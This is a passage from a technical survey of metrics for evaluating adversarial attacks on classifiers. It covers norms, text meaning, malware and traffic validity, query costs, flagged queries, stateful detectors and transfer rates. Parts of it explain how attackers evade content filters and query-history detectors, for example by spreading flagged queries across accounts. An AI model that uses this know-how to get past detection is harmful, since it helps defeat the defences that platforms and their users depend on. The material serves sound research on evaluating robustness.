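where yᵢ is the success rate at budget εᵢ. This is an average over budgets, and large budgets can easily dominate it. If the range runs from 0.01 to 0.30, more than two-thirds of the weight falls on budgets above 0.10, so two attacks that differ a lot at small budgets may get almost the same score.

### Testing with both L0 and L∞

Kotyan and Vargas argue that evaluators should test every model with one attack limited by L0 and another limited by L∞, partly because L1 and L2 don't control how an attack distributes its changes over the image. They show an altered picture that is unrecognisable although its L2 is only 356, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255. Changing a single pixel completely gives a larger L2, about 442. (The paper gives 765, which is the L1 of that change.) Changing every colour value in an image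 of 32 by 32 pixels by 10 gives an L2 of 554, yet most people would hardly notice.

The other part of their case is experimental. They attacked 100 small colour images using only the models' scores. The L0 attack could change 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels as much as it liked, and the L∞ attack could change every colour value by up to 1, 3, 5 or 10. These are the success rates at the highest setting:

| Model | L0 attack (10 pixels) | L∞ attack (changes of up to 10) |
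|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 85% | 83% |
| ResNet with adversarial training | 86% | 57% |
| AllConv | 77% | 75% |
| CapsNet | 57% | 97% |

Ten pixels and ten brightness levels are not equivalent, so comparing the two figures for one model is not very informative. Comparing models within a column is fairer. CapsNet, a network with an unusual architecture, was the hardest of the seven undefended models to fool with the L0 attack and among the easiest with the L∞ attack. Adversarial training lowered the success rate of the L∞ attack by 26 percentage points but had no effect on that of the L0 attack, probably because the model had trained on examples from an L∞ attack.

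Attacks with similar success rates can still succeed on different images. The two attacks did almost equally well on the ordinary ResNet, but about 17% of the images were vulnerable to only one of them.

These results are good evidence against relying on one norm, though they come from small samples and a single dataset. The benefits of adversarial training sometimes carry over between norms. Dong and colleagues found that models trained against L∞ attacks also resisted L2 attacks well, but it would be risky to assume the same for L0. Several budgets are still needed whichever norm is used. At the setting of 3, CapsNet was the hardest undefended model to fool with the L∞ attack, but at 10 only two of the other six were easier to fool.

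### Visual similarity

Norms don't account for where in the image a change falls or what surrounds it. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can alter nearly every value in it without visibly changing it. A faint pattern is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel, but its norm is the same on both.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images. For each window,

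SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)(2σₓₓ′ + C₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

where μ and μ′ are the mean brightness of the original and the altered window, σ² and σ′² are the variances, σₓₓ′ is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead runs both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses, weighted to match people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. LPIPS is closer to human perception in many cases, but since it relies on a neural network, an attacker could try to fool it too.

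Measures of visual similarity describe how an attack changes an image, but evaluators can't safely use them to predict whether the attack will succeed or be detected. Puccetti and colleagues ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 images and computed four norms and eight image-quality measures for each result. They hoped to find groups of attacks that altered images in similar ways and had similar rates of success and detection, so that testers could run one attack from each group. Most attacks did not fall into clear groups, and they advise against shortening the list of attacks on this basis.

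### Preserved meaning in text

A change to a text is always visible, so metrics need to assess whether the text still means the same thing. The perturbation rate is a poor measure of this. In Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", replacing "summer's" with "winter's" alters the meaning, while replacing "compare" with "compares" only introduces a grammatical error, yet both change one word in eight.

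In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the altered text kept its meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below 4, which meant "agree". In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" ride to a "baffling" one, so a classifier that then calls the review negative has arguably not made a mistake.

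The researchers next built a stricter version of TextFooler. It accepted a replacement only if the two words, and the two versions of the sentence, met much higher thresholds for automatically measured similarity, and if a grammar checker found no new errors. They set the thresholds using people's ratings. The attack's success rate against a classifier of IMDB film reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. On the other four datasets, success rates of 86.6% to 95.1% fell to between 5.3% and 14.8%.

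The attack applied the stricter rules during its search, so these figures do not show what share of the original successes were invalid. The rules may also have blocked some harmless replacements. Removing only the word-similarity threshold brought success on the IMDB reviews back up to 87.1%, so the result depends heavily on one automatic measure. But human raters judged the new examples to be better, with average scores of about 4.

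The same study shows how loose rules can distort a comparison of attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler accepted worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both search methods, GeneticAttack's had the slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

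### Validity in malware, traffic and tables

In security, an altered record may be impossible, or possible but no longer malicious. *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection* illustrates both with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. In the example, the attacker sends packets 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that is idle for more than 30 seconds.

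| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | Still a working attack |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | Harmless, because the server closes the connection |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | Impossible |

All three altered records might fool a detector. The first two each change both features by two seconds, so the two changes are the same size under every norm, but only one of the two records is an attack.

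Traffic features also depend on one another. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into those an attacker can set directly (such as duration), those that change as a result (such as packets per second), and those the attacker can't control (such as the number of packets the victim sends back). An attacker who only slows down the packets alters the duration and three rates, so L0 is 4 for a single change. An algorithm that altered the duration alone would have a lower L0 but produce a record whose duration and rates are inconsistent.

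Ben-Tov and colleagues build validity into the success rate:

feasible success rate = (altered inputs that the model misclassifies and that satisfy all the constraints) / (test inputs)

Ben-Tov and colleagues extract the constraints automatically from real data. For example, a record of a web page cannot have 100% empty links and 20% links to other sites. The score is reliable only if the constraints are accurate. Constraints that are too loose accept impossible records, and constraints that are too strict reject real ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measure both kinds of error before using a set of constraints.

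For malware, the equivalent test is whether the altered program still does what the original did. *PhantomCall* (2026) reports a semantics preservation rate, the share of successful evasions that still behave like the original malware. Because this rate covers only successful evasions, multiplying it by the attack success rate gives the share of all samples that evade the detector and still work. For example, if 80% of samples evade the detector and 75% of those still work, that share is 60%.

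### Success rates without the invalid examples

Some studies skip these checks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests phishing and intrusion detectors, acknowledges that its attacks may produce records that no real traffic could generate. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much such records can matter. They ran seven standard attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a well-known set of traffic records, and discarded altered records that broke the rules of network protocols or had impossible values. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the records were invalid. They then submitted the examples to other models and compared what they call the "severity" of the attacks before and after filtering:

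| Target model | Attack | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | PGD | 53.80% | 1.70% |
| Random forest | PGD | 48.03% | 4.27% |
| Random forest | Carlini and Wagner | 39.20% | 31.39% |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 54.38% | 0.16% |
| Nearest neighbours | Papernot and colleagues | 35.39% | 44.13% |

PGD is a gradient-based attack that alters every feature slightly, which works for pixels but works very poorly for traffic records. The Carlini and Wagner attack makes smaller changes and kept most of its effect against the random forest.

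The size of these drops is hard to interpret because the paper never defines severity. If severity were the share of all attempts that succeed, removing invalid successes could only lower it, but one figure rose, so the denominator may also have changed. The filter printed in the paper also keeps only TCP traffic, so it would discard valid attacks that use other transport protocols. The study shows that many of the altered records were unusable, but it is weaker evidence of how often a careful attacker would succeed.

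A careful attacker would repair the altered records. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* ran each attack and then corrected the records it had altered. At a budget of 0.1, the corrections lowered the success rate of a one-step gradient attack by 12.2 percentage points and that of PGD by 15.8, averaged over four datasets.

Zaro made the corrections after every step so that the attack could adapt to them. Before the corrections, 74% to 93% of the altered records were inconsistent, for example because the bytes per second did not match the total bytes and the duration. Correcting them barely changed detection rates. Under a score-based attack at the largest budget, one neural network detected 18.7% of malicious traffic without corrections and 20.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tree-based detectors caught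 more than 99% either way, so there were few evasions for the corrections to prevent.

The three studies used different data and models, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern makes sense. Discarding invalid records shows how badly an attack fails when it ignores the rules, while building the rules into the search comes closer to what a competent attacker could do. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the same pattern with tabular data. Under one set of constraints, a better attack reached a feasible success rate of 87.6%, compared with at most 60.0% for earlier attacks, whose lower rates had led other researchers to believe that constraints make models safer. Zaro's corrections still don't guarantee validity, because a record can be consistent even if no real sequence of packets would produce it.

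*Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025) proposes counting invalid or distant examples as successes, but with less weight. This makes the score harder to interpret because it is no longer a proportion of examples. It is simpler to count invalid examples as failures and report the size of the valid changes separately.

### Measuring change in a black-box setting

An attacker or tester can compute every norm, SSIM and LPIPS without access to the target model. Finding the smallest change that succeeds is harder because they have to query the model to learn which changes work, though they only need the labels it returns. Validity checks don't involve the model, but they require knowledge of the network, the file format or the language.

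However, the measured change may differ from the change that reaches the model. Many systems resize or compress images before classifying them, sometimes as a defence. Suppose a system reduces each colour value from 256 levels to 8, spaced about 36 apart. A change of 8 will often disappear, but if it pushes a value across a rounding boundary, the model receives a change of about 36. Neither the attacker nor an outside tester would know which had happened. Shrinking a large photograph blends many pixels into one, so the L0 of the submitted file is a poor measure of how many of the model's inputs changed.

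The gap is wider for network traffic. In the systems that Debicha and colleagues describe, a separate program turns the packets into features such as duration and byte counts, and the detector receives only a processed version of these. An outside attacker controls the packets but has to guess which features the program extracts, so the attacker can count the added bytes exactly but only estimate how much the detector's input has changed. Black-box results should therefore give the size of the change in the file or traffic as submitted, and state any processing that the tester knows about. Otherwise, two systems that receive identical files may appear to face the same perturbation budget even though the inputs to their models change by different amounts.

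## Queries, computing time and alarms as measures of cost

Success rates and sizes of change don't show how many queries an attack needs, so most studies of query-based attacks also report that number. The attacker can count queries exactly without seeing inside the model, and newer attacks need far fewer. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a method that needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that the first label-only attack, the Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later label-only attacks reduced this by a factor of between 10 and 1,000.

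### Means, medians and query budgets

Suppose an evaluator runs an attack on n inputs and stops each attempt at a query budget of Q. The attack succeeds on s of the inputs, after qᵢ queries on input i. The average number of queries can cover the successes alone, or it can cover every input and count each failure as Q queries:

mean over successes = Σ qᵢ / s

mean over all inputs = [Σ qᵢ + (n − s) · Q] / n

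Both sums include only the successes. The two means can rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose two attacks are each tested on 100 inputs, with a cap of 10,000 queries per input. Attack A succeeds on 60 inputs, using 200 queries on each. Attack B matches this on the same 60 inputs and also succeeds on 35 others, using 4,000 queries on each.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 95% |
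| Mean over successes | 200 | 1,600 |
| Median over successes | 200 | 200 |
| Mean over all inputs, failures counted as 10,000 | 4,120 | 2,020 |

B is at least as good as A on every input, but A appears eight times as efficient when measured by the mean over successes. As with the mean size of a change, A looks better only because it failed on the harder inputs. With the median over successes, B's score is no worse for including the harder inputs, but it is no better either.

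B does better on the mean over all inputs, which is the average number of queries per input for an attacker who gives up after 10,000. For an attacker who doesn't mind which input an adversarial example comes from, the more relevant measure is the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. This gives the average number of queries per adversarial example, which is about 6,870 for A and 2,130 for B.

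If each failure is counted as using the maximum number of queries allowed, the average depends on that cap. With a cap of 1,000 queries, both attacks would average 520, because B would be cut off before its harder successes. With a cap of 100,000 and no further successes, A would average 40,120 and B 6,520. The average is therefore meaningless unless the evaluator states the cap.

The success rate within a query budget avoids averaging altogether:

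success within q queries = (inputs on which the attack succeeds after at most q queries) / n

Plotting the success rate within q queries for every q up to the cap gives a curve of success against queries. Both attacks' curves jump to 60% at 200 queries, but A's stays there while B's later rises to 95% at 4,000. B therefore does at least as well as A at every query budget. The area above the curve, up to the cap of 10,000, equals the mean number of queries over all inputs, with failures counted at the cap. For A it is 200 × 1 + 9,800 × 0.4 = 4,120. Readers can thus get the average from the curve, as well as the success rate at their own limit, such as 500 queries.

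For label-only attacks, which usually start from an input that already gets the wrong label, the evaluator has to plot the size of the remaining change against the number of queries, or count a success only once the change is within the perturbation budget. (For language models, the nearest equivalent of the query budget is the number of attempts allowed per request.)

Evaluators also need to say which queries they count, because an attacker may first query the target many times to build a copy of it and then use that copy in every later attack. Suya and colleagues mention that one copying method, DisGUIDE, needs at least 4 million queries for a classifier of small images. Four million queries spread over 1,000 attacked images add 4,000 to each, which is more than many attacks need per image, but over a million images they add only four to each.

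### BlackboxBench

Query counts from separate papers are hard to compare because the target models, query caps and perturbation budgets differ. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 59 attacks published between 2017 and 2023 under common conditions. Thirty are transfer attacks and 29 are query-based. Of the query-based attacks, 16 use scores and 13 use only labels. The code divides each query-based attack into the same steps: choose a starting point, query the model, generate a change, and decide whether to keep it. Two attacks therefore differ only in how they carry out those steps, not in incidental features of the original code.

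The researchers ran each attack with and without a chosen target label, and with limits on L2 and on L∞. They used a standard set of 10,000 small images and, for the query-based attacks, 1,000 larger photographs, one from each ImageNet class. They ran 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack on a whole dataset against one model in one setting. All but 1,618 tested transfer attacks. They capped untargeted attacks at 10,000 queries but allowed targeted attacks 100,000, because most targeted attacks would not have produced even one adversarial example within 10,000.

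When the target returned only labels, an attack called CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four settings. RayS was the best of the attacks that search at random instead of estimating a gradient. When the target returned scores, MCG came first and PRGF was close behind. The Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best method that estimates gradients from the target's answers alone. CISA, MCG and PRGF all use surrogate models to decide which changes to try, so RayS, the Square Attack and SignHunter are more relevant to someone who has no suitable surrogate.

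Targeted attacks still succeed far less often when the attacker sees only the predicted label than when it sees the full scores. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores almost always succeed within the same limit.

The perturbation budget matters as much as the query budget. When Zheng and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, NES, the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, succeeded on 79%, and all the others succeeded on 100%. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, which can make the task easy or very hard.

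Images also vary greatly in how hard they are to attack. Some resisted almost every attack or took very many queries, and the researchers found that these images tend to lie far from the boundary where the model's answer changes. Averages over 1,000 images were still stable, as five random selections of one image per class gave similar results and the same ranking of attacks. Much smaller samples are less reliable, but they have been common in tests on commercial systems, where every query costs money. Debenedetti and colleagues cite earlier label-only attacks on such systems that used three to five images.

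The benchmark's averages cover only successful attacks, so they have the weakness illustrated by the example of A and B. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered success rates a good deal but left the number of queries about the same as for an undefended model. Adding random noise to each input raised the number of queries but lowered success rates only slightly. However, the average for the adversarially trained model leaves out the images on which the attack used its whole budget and failed, and there were many more of these than for the undefended model. Counting them at the cap would raise the average sharply, so the similar averages don't show that attacking an adversarially trained model takes no more queries.

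Zheng and colleagues compare how hard models are to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate, with a higher ratio meaning a harder model. Suppose an attack performs like A on one model (200 queries, 60% success) and like B on another (1,600 queries, 95% success). The ratios are 200 / 0.60 = 333 and 1,600 / 0.95 = 1,684, so the second model looks five times as hard, although the attack does at least as well against it on every input. The ratio is therefore unreliable when the model that takes more queries also has the higher attack success rate. In the benchmark, the ratio ranks ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 as hardest, which is probably right because attacks on them mostly needed more queries and succeeded less often.

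### Equal access to surrogates

New attacks often beat older ones partly because they assume the attacker has more resources, such as surrogate models. Suya and colleagues tested this on ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that uses the gradients of surrogate models to choose which directions to try on the target. Its inventors had reported that it needs fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues asked how the Square Attack would perform if the attacker had the same surrogates.

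They responded with a very simple hybrid attack. They used four surrogate models to craft an adversarial example for each image, submitted it to the target, and ran the Square Attack only if it failed. The rest of the set-up was the same as in the ODS-RGF paper.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid of transfer and Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

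ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as the plain Square Attack, as originally claimed. But the hybrid, which is easy to assemble from existing components, needs less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeds slightly more often. The surrogates are useful, but ODS-RGF benefits less from them than the hybrid does.

The average of 117 queries may be far from what a typical image took, because an image whose first adversarial example works needs only one query. If the remaining images each took the usual 2,317, about 95% of images would have needed only one. The hybrid's average therefore depends mostly on how well examples transfer from these surrogates to this target, and it could be much higher for an attacker whose surrogates resemble the target less.

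The same caution applies to the leading attacks in BlackboxBench. A fair test of MCG's method would compare it with attacks that use no surrogates and with other ways of using the same surrogates, including this hybrid.

### Running time

A transfer attack sends no queries while it searches, so its cost is measured by how much computing it does on the attacker's own machine. To equalise this, researchers usually give every attack the same number of iterations, or rounds of adjusting the image, typically ten for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues object that an attacker has no reason to stop after a fixed number of rounds. An attacker with a deadline wants whichever attack succeeds most often in the time available, and a round can take far longer in one attack than in another.

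Researchers compared 11 transfer attacks whose running times varied widely, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all the target models classified correctly. The main comparison used targeted attacks. The researchers first ran each attack for 100 iterations instead of the usual 40, and most attacks improved. They then gave every attack 30 minutes for each batch of five images.

Some rankings changed when attacks were given equal computing time instead of equal numbers of iterations. SMI-FGSM was slightly better than MIDI-FGSM at equal iterations, even after 100, but MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast and did better with equal time. The usual comparison at 40 iterations makes MIDI-FGSM, one of the better options, look weak, because it succeeded less than 20% of the time at that point. With enough iterations its success rate rose to nearly 80%, and it still finished before Admix-FGSM, a slower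 attack, had completed 40.

Running an attack for longer does not always help. MIDI-FGSM's success rate fluctuated between 70% and 80% late in the run. Another attack, in an untargeted test against an adversarially trained model, peaked after about ten iterations and then got worse, although it was still improving as measured on the surrogates. Zheng and colleagues found a similar decline in several attacks that accumulate gradients from earlier iterations. These did best at ten iterations, while most others improved up to about 50 and then levelled off.

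The stopping point is therefore part of the attack. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost at once, long before they reached their best results on the target, so stopping at the first success on the surrogates would be much too early. An evaluator can see the success rate on the target after every round, but an attacker without query access cannot, so reporting each attack's best round would credit the attacker with information they don't have. The evaluator should fix a stopping rule in advance that uses only the surrogates or elapsed time.

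Running times depend on the hardware and on how well the code is written, which is the main objection to comparing them. A graphics card with more memory could process larger batches, which would speed up some attacks more than others and might reverse the order again. Suya and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They ran one experiment at a time on the same machine, with a single Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti card, and used batches of five so that every attack would fit in its memory. They preferred total time to a count of operations because the parts of an attack take different times on different machines, but they grant that both measures have merits.

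The objection matters most when differences are small. A twofold difference in speed may well persist on another machine, while a difference of 10% could come from a few lines of code. Counting gradient calculations would give a figure that doesn't depend on the hardware, though it would miss whatever else the attack computes. The most useful report gives the curve of success against time, describes the machine, and includes the number of gradient calculations so that others can convert the result. Counting iterations is a good substitute only when each iteration involves about the same amount of computation.

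Query-based attacks also use computing time, and the attack that needs the fewest queries may not be the fastest. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with BayesOpt, a label-only attack that chooses each query using a statistical model of all its past ones. BayesOpt succeeded more often when queries were few, but RayS succeeded much more often within a given running time, because BayesOpt's calculations slow down as its record of queries grows. An attacker who pays for every query might choose BayesOpt, while one who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own computer would choose RayS. When full scores were available, the Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both measures.

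That last comparison also shows how easy an untargeted test can be. The Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, before receiving any feedback from the model, so a 35% success rate at a small budget would not be evidence that an attack's search works.

### Queries that raise alarms

Counting all queries equally makes sense if each one costs the same, as when a service charges a fixed fee per query. But many systems that attackers want to fool exist to catch forbidden material, and a query that the system catches can do the attacker far more harm than one it lets through. A social media site will accept a thousand holiday photographs from one user, but may suspend the account after a handful of banned images.

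Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the target model labels it as bad, whether or not it really is. They define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Label-only access is enough to count both.

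They then measured both numbers for existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet has no forbidden content, so they treated each image's original label as the "bad" one that the attacker wants to escape. The figures are the median numbers of queries each attack needed to bring the median change down to 10 for L2 or 8/255 for L∞.

| Attack | Limit on | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
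|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. Even RayS, which needs few queries, would have triggered 244 alarms for one image. For each norm, the attacks rank in the same order by total queries as by flagged queries, but the gaps between them differ. OPT makes more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack but only 29% more flagged ones.

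The order can reverse when an attack is designed to reduce alarms. Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS and a modified version of it on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. RayS is better if only the total matters, but the modified version is better once a flagged query counts about twice as much as an unflagged one. Both attacks had a perturbation budget four times as large as in the ImageNet test. The commercial detector was much harder to fool, probably because it accepts only ordinary image files, which can't store very small changes. Query counts from laboratory models that accept arbitrarily small changes may therefore be too low for real services.

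The cost of a flagged query is uncertain because platforms reveal little about their filters. The researchers estimated that it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query, which they call an educated guess. They based the estimate on rules that Facebook and Twitter had published by 2023. Facebook, for example, allowed 1,000 photographs in an album but stopped a user from posting for a day after seven violations.

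At such ratios the modified RayS is clearly the cheaper attack, but the case of HopSkipJump is less clear. On the ImageNet classifier, a modified version with a limit on L2 reduced flagged queries by about a third but made some 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. By those figures, the modified version is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than roughly 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one, and that threshold is well inside the estimated range. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report both counts, so that readers can apply the costs of the system they care about.

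The formula also gives every alarm the same weight, while real penalties often come in steps. If a platform blocks an account at the seventh violation, the first six may have no consequences for the attacker. Under that rule, RayS would need 25 accounts for its 172 flagged queries, and the modified version would need 12 for its 79. Where the rule is known, the number of blocked accounts is easier to interpret than a weighted sum of queries.

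### Scoring defences that watch query histories

The flagged queries in the previous tests are those that the classifier itself labels as bad. A stateful detector, which compares each query with earlier ones, can also raise an alarm over a query that looks harmless on its own. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first such defence and scored it by how many times it detects an attack before the attack succeeds. In the paper's set-up, the operator cancels the user's account at each detection, so this is also the number of accounts the attacker has to create.

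The detector stores each user's recent queries and measures the average distance from every new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among them. If the distance is below a threshold, it reports an attack and clears the stored queries. The researchers tested two standard label-only attacks on a classifier of small images:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
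| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |

The defence looks worthless if judged by the success rate alone, because that rate assumes an attacker who can always open another account. Counting detections shows that the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example. The strength of the defence therefore depends on the price of an account.

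Detection counts also need care, because a detector that clears its memory after each alarm has to collect new queries before it can raise another. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that such a detector can report at most one attack per k + 1 queries, where k is the number of neighbours it uses, and proposes a separate "detection coefficient" to score it. With 50 neighbours, the limit is one detection per 51 queries. Dividing the queries in the table by 51 gives 6,376 for NES and 289 for the Boundary Attack, almost exactly the actual counts of 6,377 and 288. The detector was therefore raising alarms about as often as it could, so the difference between the two counts reflects the length of the attacks and is not evidence that NES is easier to recognise.

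Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, use two other metrics:

attack detection rate = (attacks detected at some point before they succeed) / (all attacks)

attack query coverage = (queries in an attack that the defence flags) / (all queries in that attack)

The detection rate is the natural choice if one alarm ends the attack. Coverage is more informative if the attacker can continue from another account, because every query that the detector misses still returns a useful answer. A defence can have a perfect detection rate and very low coverage. Li and colleagues report that the detector of Chen and colleagues covers less than 2% of an attack's queries. The figure is this low because the detector clears its memory and so flags only one query in 51, or 1.96%. It doesn't mean that the detector failed to recognise the rest.

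Blacklight keeps its record after an alarm and compares short fingerprints of the images. It detected most attacks within their first two to six queries and flagged over 90% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack. When it also rejected the queries it flagged, the success rate of attackers who kept querying fell to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% against the earlier detector. This test is the most direct measure of protection because it includes the effect of the alarms on the attack. But the attackers did not know about the defence, so the results are only a minimum test.

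Evaluators can also score a defence by plotting attack success against the number of queries. *MalProtect* (2023) plots the evasion rate of an attack on malware detectors against the maximum number of queries. The attack evaded detection over 70% of the time on average without a stateful defence, and over 60% of the time in most cases with earlier stateful defences. With MalProtect, which looks for more than similarity between queries, the evasion rate peaked at about 18%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest another score, the number of flagged queries before an attack succeeds. This number is undefined for attacks that never succeed, so the evaluator would again have to count failures at a cap or plot success against flagged queries.

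Some of these scores are available only to the operator or to an evaluator working with the operator. A user learns about an alarm from its consequences, such as a ban. Chen and colleagues suggest that the operator might delay the ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it. An outside tester could then measure success and total queries but not coverage.

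These scores mean little without the false positive rate, since a defence that flagged every query would detect every attack immediately. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between detection and false alarms as fundamental to stateful defences, whose designers usually settle it by choosing a similarity threshold that works well in tests. Chen and colleagues set theirs so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if a user submitted them in random order. But real users often submit similar images, which are rare in a random sequence of photographs, so evaluators should measure the false positive rate on the kind of traffic the system receives.

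## Measuring whether attacks transfer between models

A detector that watches query histories has nothing to work with if the attacker makes no queries. A transfer attacker does all the searching on a surrogate, so the main question is how often the resulting examples fool the target. A test of this has five steps:

1. Choose the inputs, such as 1,000 photographs.
2. Run the attack on the surrogate to get one altered version of each input.
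3. Select the candidates. Some evaluators keep every altered input, and others keep only those that fool the surrogate.
4. Submit the candidates to the target.
5. Count how many fool the target, and divide.

The choice of candidates leads to two different transfer rates:

conditional rate = (inputs whose altered version fools both models) / (inputs whose altered version fools the surrogate)

unconditional rate = (inputs whose altered version fools the target) / (all inputs)

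Either rate can be untargeted, or targeted if only the attacker's chosen label counts as fooling a model. Both require only one query per example and the label the model returns.

Suppose an evaluator tests two methods on the same 1,000 inputs:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs that fool the surrogate | 400 | 1,000 |
| Of those, altered inputs that fool the target | 240 | 400 |
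| Conditional rate | 60% | 40% |
| Unconditional rate | 24% | 40% |

If the attacker discards the 600 examples that failed on the surrogate, A's unconditional rate is its crafting rate (40%) multiplied by its conditional rate (60%), which is 24%. If the attacker also submitted those 600 and 60 of them fooled the target, the unconditional rate would rise to 30%.

The conditional rate is calculated on different inputs for each method. A's 400 inputs are probably the easier ones, and B's 400 successes might include all 240 of A's. B would then succeed on every input that A does, plus 160 others, but would still have the lower conditional rate.

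B is therefore the better choice for an attacker who needs to get one particular file past the target. The conditional rate matters more to an attacker who has plenty of files and wants to avoid failed attempts, since each one might raise an alarm. A succeeds 240 times and fails 160 times, while B succeeds 400 times and fails 600 times.

The two rates are almost equal if nearly every example fools the surrogate. In one experiment in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tuned their attacks to fool the surrogate this often.

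Targeted and untargeted rates can also rank attacks differently. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) altered ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255 so that the surrogate's internal responses resembled those for a randomly chosen wrong label. On one undefended target, a version of the attack that also moved the image away from its original class caused errors on 91.9% of images but produced the chosen label on only 21.7%. Another version, which made the internal responses as different as possible from the original ones, caused errors on 81.2% and produced the chosen label on 29.0%.

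### Inputs the target already gets wrong

Suppose the target in the example mislabels 100 of the 1,000 inputs before any attack, and still mislabels them afterwards. Suppose also that 80 of these are among the 400 on which A fools the surrogate. The attacks then caused only 160 of A's 240 errors and 300 of B's 400. Without the 100 inputs, the rates are:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rate | 160 / 320 = 50% | 300 / 900 = 33% |
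| Unconditional rate | 160 / 900 = 18% | 300 / 900 = 33% |

The distortion is worst when transfer is rare. Inkawhich and colleagues avoid it by counting only images that both the surrogate and the target label correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 samples that every surrogate and every target classified correctly. All the rates then have the same denominator, which makes them easier to compare. But the rule removes difficult inputs, so the rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary data. Adding models to the study makes the remaining inputs easier still.

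Another option is to count changed labels. The formal definition in *Transferability in Machine Learning* is the number of inputs for which

f′(x) ≠ f′(x + δ)

where f′ is the target and δ is the change crafted on the surrogate. This leaves out unchanged mistakes but counts corrections. The paper's results use yet another rule, the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, which includes old mistakes.

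### Early tests on hosted models

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reported some of the best-known early transfer rates. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a network on them and returned only labels. To train a surrogate, they started with 150 other digits, added synthetic variations, and queried MetaMind's model for the labels. They then altered 10,000 test digits in a single gradient step, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range.

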